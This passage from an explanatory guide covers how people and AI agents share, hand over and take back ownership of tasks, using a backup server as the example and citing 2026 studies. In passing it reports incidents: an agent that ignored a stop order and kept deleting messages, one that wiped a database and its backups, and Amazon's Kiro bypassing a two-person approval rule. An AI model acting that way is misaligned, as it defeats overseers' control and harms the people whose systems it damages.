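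Something similar could easily happen on the small server. The administrator asks the agent to make sure the backup includes the website's images, then excludes a folder called "media" to save space, forgetting that the images are in it. The agent should point out the conflict rather than quietly restore the folder or report that the job is done. It could write: "You excluded 'media', which contains the images you asked me to back up. Should I exclude only the videos?" If the web developer had asked for the images instead, the agent would simply keep the exclusion and tell the developer, because the administrator owns the backup.

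SWE-Touch measures whether an agent can finish the original task despite the user, not whether it would handle such a conversation well. Its simulated user never admits a mistake, and the score depends only on the tests, so an agent that explained the conflict and left the decision to the user would fail.

### Working out what an edit is for

Most edits aren't mistakes, but an agent can still misunderstand them. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with professional designers who shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a design program. In the first study, ten designers made parts of a web page while watching the agent work step by step. Seeing its progress gave them ideas for joining in. For example, several wanted to show the agent a change instead of describing it.

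The agent, however, tracked changes to the canvas without recording who had made them. It sometimes reverted a designer's edit or misunderstood its purpose. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked, so the project lost the later contributions they withheld as well as the reverted edits.

Son and colleagues then built a second system, CLEO, which handles edits in three parts:

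1. One part looks for changes that the person made while the agent was inactive.
2. Another separates the person's actions from the agent's while both are working.
3. A third updates the agent's plan, but only if the person's actions conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Otherwise CLEO treats them as independent work and carries on.

Twelve designers each used CLEO for two design tasks, then discussed recordings of their work. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request. Designers worked alongside the agent in 33.7% of turns, gave it new instructions or another task in 26.7%, and stopped it in 7.1%. They left it alone for at least part of 69.4% of turns. These shares overlap because a designer could do several of these in one turn.

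The two studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much CLEO's handling of edits increased joint work. They do show that people join in for different reasons, and Son and colleagues suggest different responses to those reasons. The examples in the last column apply their suggestions to the small server.

| What the person does | How the agent should respond | Example |
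|---|---|---|
| Changes one thing the agent made | Keep the change | The administrator corrects a folder name |
| Changes one thing to demonstrate a style | Make the same change to similar things | The administrator adds a date to one file name and wants dates on all of them |
| Finishes a task on the agent's list | Remove it from the plan | The administrator runs June's test restore |
| Copies unfinished work and edits the copy | Continue with the original and leave the copy alone | The administrator tries out a new backup script in a personal folder |

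The first two rows can look the same on the screen. If the agent can't tell whether the administrator wants one date or a date on every file, it should keep the one date and ask about the other files.

### Settings that people treat as their own

People also develop a sense of ownership that no declaration records. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, gave 30 people in 14 teams a shared text editor for a week. Team members could create AI agents by writing a profile of each agent's role and skills. Anyone could edit any profile, but people made only 11 edits, 10 of them to agents they had created themselves.

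In interviews, participants said they knew what to expect from their own agents and didn't want to come back and find them different. One participant saw a partner's agent almost as the partner. But most teams were happy to use each other's agents and to accept or reject the agents' suggestions. They distinguished between using something and changing how it works, much as the model declaration separates "Others may" from "Owner".

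Eleven changes is a small sample, and nearly all the participants already knew their teammates, but the result is still a good reason for an agent to be careful with settings that have no recorded owner. The web developer who wrote the instructions for a reporting script may regard them as personal even though everybody reads the reports. The agent can use the script freely but should ask before rewriting it.

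Lehmann and colleagues also avoided lost updates by design. Their agents could only comment on the text, and a person had to accept a suggestion before it went into the document. They chose this partly because earlier research had found that people can take edits to their writing as criticism. But agents wrote 376 of the 468 comments, and some participants felt overwhelmed and ignored some of the comments. People accepted 136 suggestions that answered somebody's comment, but only 16 that agents made unprompted.

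### Handing over a domain

Sharing a domain takes constant attention, so it may eventually be simpler to transfer it to one owner. Suppose the administrator decides the agent should own the nightly backup. The studies above suggest a five-step handover, although nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Announce the change. The administrator tells the agent, and everybody who relies on the backups, what will change hands and when. The administrator remains the owner until the agent accepts.
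2. Finish or stop the current work. The administrator completes any change already under way, or puts the system back to its last working state.
3. Pass on the state. The administrator writes down what is finished, what is half done and the reasons for unusual settings.
4. Confirm. The agent replies with what it will do from now on. As with a field in Kubernetes, it takes over before the administrator lets go, so the old timer keeps running until the agent has restored a copy of its first backup.
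5. Update the declaration. The administrator changes the owner's name, adjusts the permissions to match and switches off the old timer.

The note for the third step can be short.

```
DOMAIN:      nightly backup, from administrator to agent, Monday 9 a.m.
Finished:    the website's images are in the backup
Half done:   moving old copies to the new disk; about half are still to move
Reasons:     60 days of copies, because the accountant finds errors late
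Promises:    the web developer gets a week's notice of any new folder
Excluded:    how long to keep copies; the administrator still decides that
```

The line for reasons is there because an agent often mistakes its predecessor's work for a failed attempt at its own task, as Mediratta and colleagues found. Without that line, the agent might decide that 60 days is an error and free up the disk space.

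The second step is harder when the domain goes from an agent back to a person, because the agent may not stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents and has a category for cases in which somebody tries to stop an agent or take over but doesn't regain control. This category seems to include the case of the safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her messages after she told it to stop. Sometimes nobody has time to intervene, as when a Cursor agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Public reports alone can't show how common either problem is.

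The administrator therefore needs a way to stop the agent that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as ending its process or withdrawing its access. The administrator also needs to cancel the agent's scheduled sessions, or one may start the next morning and continue the old work.

Existing products focus on the third step. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio can pass a customer's conversation, with its history, from an AI agent to a human employee, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary. Neither product's documentation describes checking whether the employee has understood. A full history may make misunderstandings more likely if the employee has only two minutes to read it. On the server, a better check would be to ask the new owner which copies are still on the old disk.

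The last step is easy to forget because everything already works. But Xu and Wu found that agents tend to follow outdated files. If the declaration still names the old timer, an agent in a new session could conclude that the timer is missing and put it back.

Permissions can also remain in place after the work they were granted for is done. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent on the small server should get its own account with access to the backups rather than the administrator's password. The administrator could then keep read access and give up the rest.

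### Taking a task back midway

A person may want to take over while the agent is in the middle of a task, with no time for five steps. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses a self-parking car to distinguish several kinds of intervention. The driver can stop the car and let it resume, take full control and park it herself, or take over only the changes of direction. On the server, the administrator might pause the move to the new disk, finish it by hand, or only choose which copies go first.

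If it isn't clear what the administrator means, the agent should stop first and then ask. Son and colleagues propose that an agent finish its current operation and pause before the next one. That works if the operation is copying one file. An agent moving 200 GB should divide the work into smaller steps beforehand, so that it can stop at any time without leaving a damaged copy. Once it stops, it should report what it has and hasn't finished in one or two sentences, such as "I have moved the copies up to 12 May, and the rest are still on the old disk".

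Agents also can't assume that they will get the task back. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people each completing 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help. The participants intervened to correct errors, to express preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to get past pages that the agent couldn't operate. The researchers found four groups. One intervened early, briefly and selectively, and consistently returned control. Another intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. A third alternated with the agent throughout, and the last hardly intervened.

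Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a person would step in. The best scored 0.30 at identifying these moments, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a "take over" button is still more reliable than guessing from the person's behaviour. Guessing is also unreliable when a task is being handed back. If the administrator stops typing for ten minutes, they may be returning the task to the agent, or they may be on the phone. Unless they have agreed on a time limit, the agent should wait for an explicit "carry on".

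*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, lets an expert take control, correct an error and hand the task back. The agent then continues from the changed state. To do this on the server, the agent has to reread the settings instead of relying on its old plan. It should drop any steps the administrator has already done, and raise any change that conflicts with the rest of the task before it continues.

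An administrator who takes back one task from an agent doesn't change who owns the domain. But if the administrator takes back the same task every week, the declaration is probably wrong, and the administrator and the agent should agree on a new division.

### When the owner leaves without notice

An owner who disappears skips all five steps. Nobody announces anything, the latest change may be half done, and the owner's reasons for the settings are lost. The Basic Compact rules out leaving without notice, but the company still has to deal with it when it happens.

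Suppose the administrator leaves the company on bad terms while still owning the backups. The agent notices that two messages about a full disk have gone unanswered for a week and tells the director, who has to appoint a new owner. The director can ask the agent to reconstruct the missing handover note from the server.

The agent can find much of what belongs in the note. The timers show what runs and when, the logs show what last succeeded, and the change history may show what the administrator was working on. The agent should mark each line of the note as found or inferred. "The backup runs at 2 a.m." comes from the timer, whereas "the administrator wanted to keep copies for 60 days because of the accountant" might be a guess from an old email. An unexplained setting, such as the old database version, should stay as it is until somebody finds the reason for it or tests a change on a copy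 of the server.

The director also has to withdraw the administrator's access, but closing the account could stop the nightly backup if it runs under that account. The new owner should first move the job to an account that belongs to the company, check that a backup succeeds and restore a copy. If the company has reason to fear sabotage, it should instead close the account at once and make a full backup by other means the same day.

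An agent can also disappear, for example when the company cancels its subscription or replaces the model. The new agent starts without the old one's conversations, so anything the old agent never wrote down is lost. The owner of a domain, whether a person or an agent, should therefore keep the handover note up to date. The agent could add a line whenever it leaves a job half done, and the administrator could read the note at the monthly review and ask about anything unclear.
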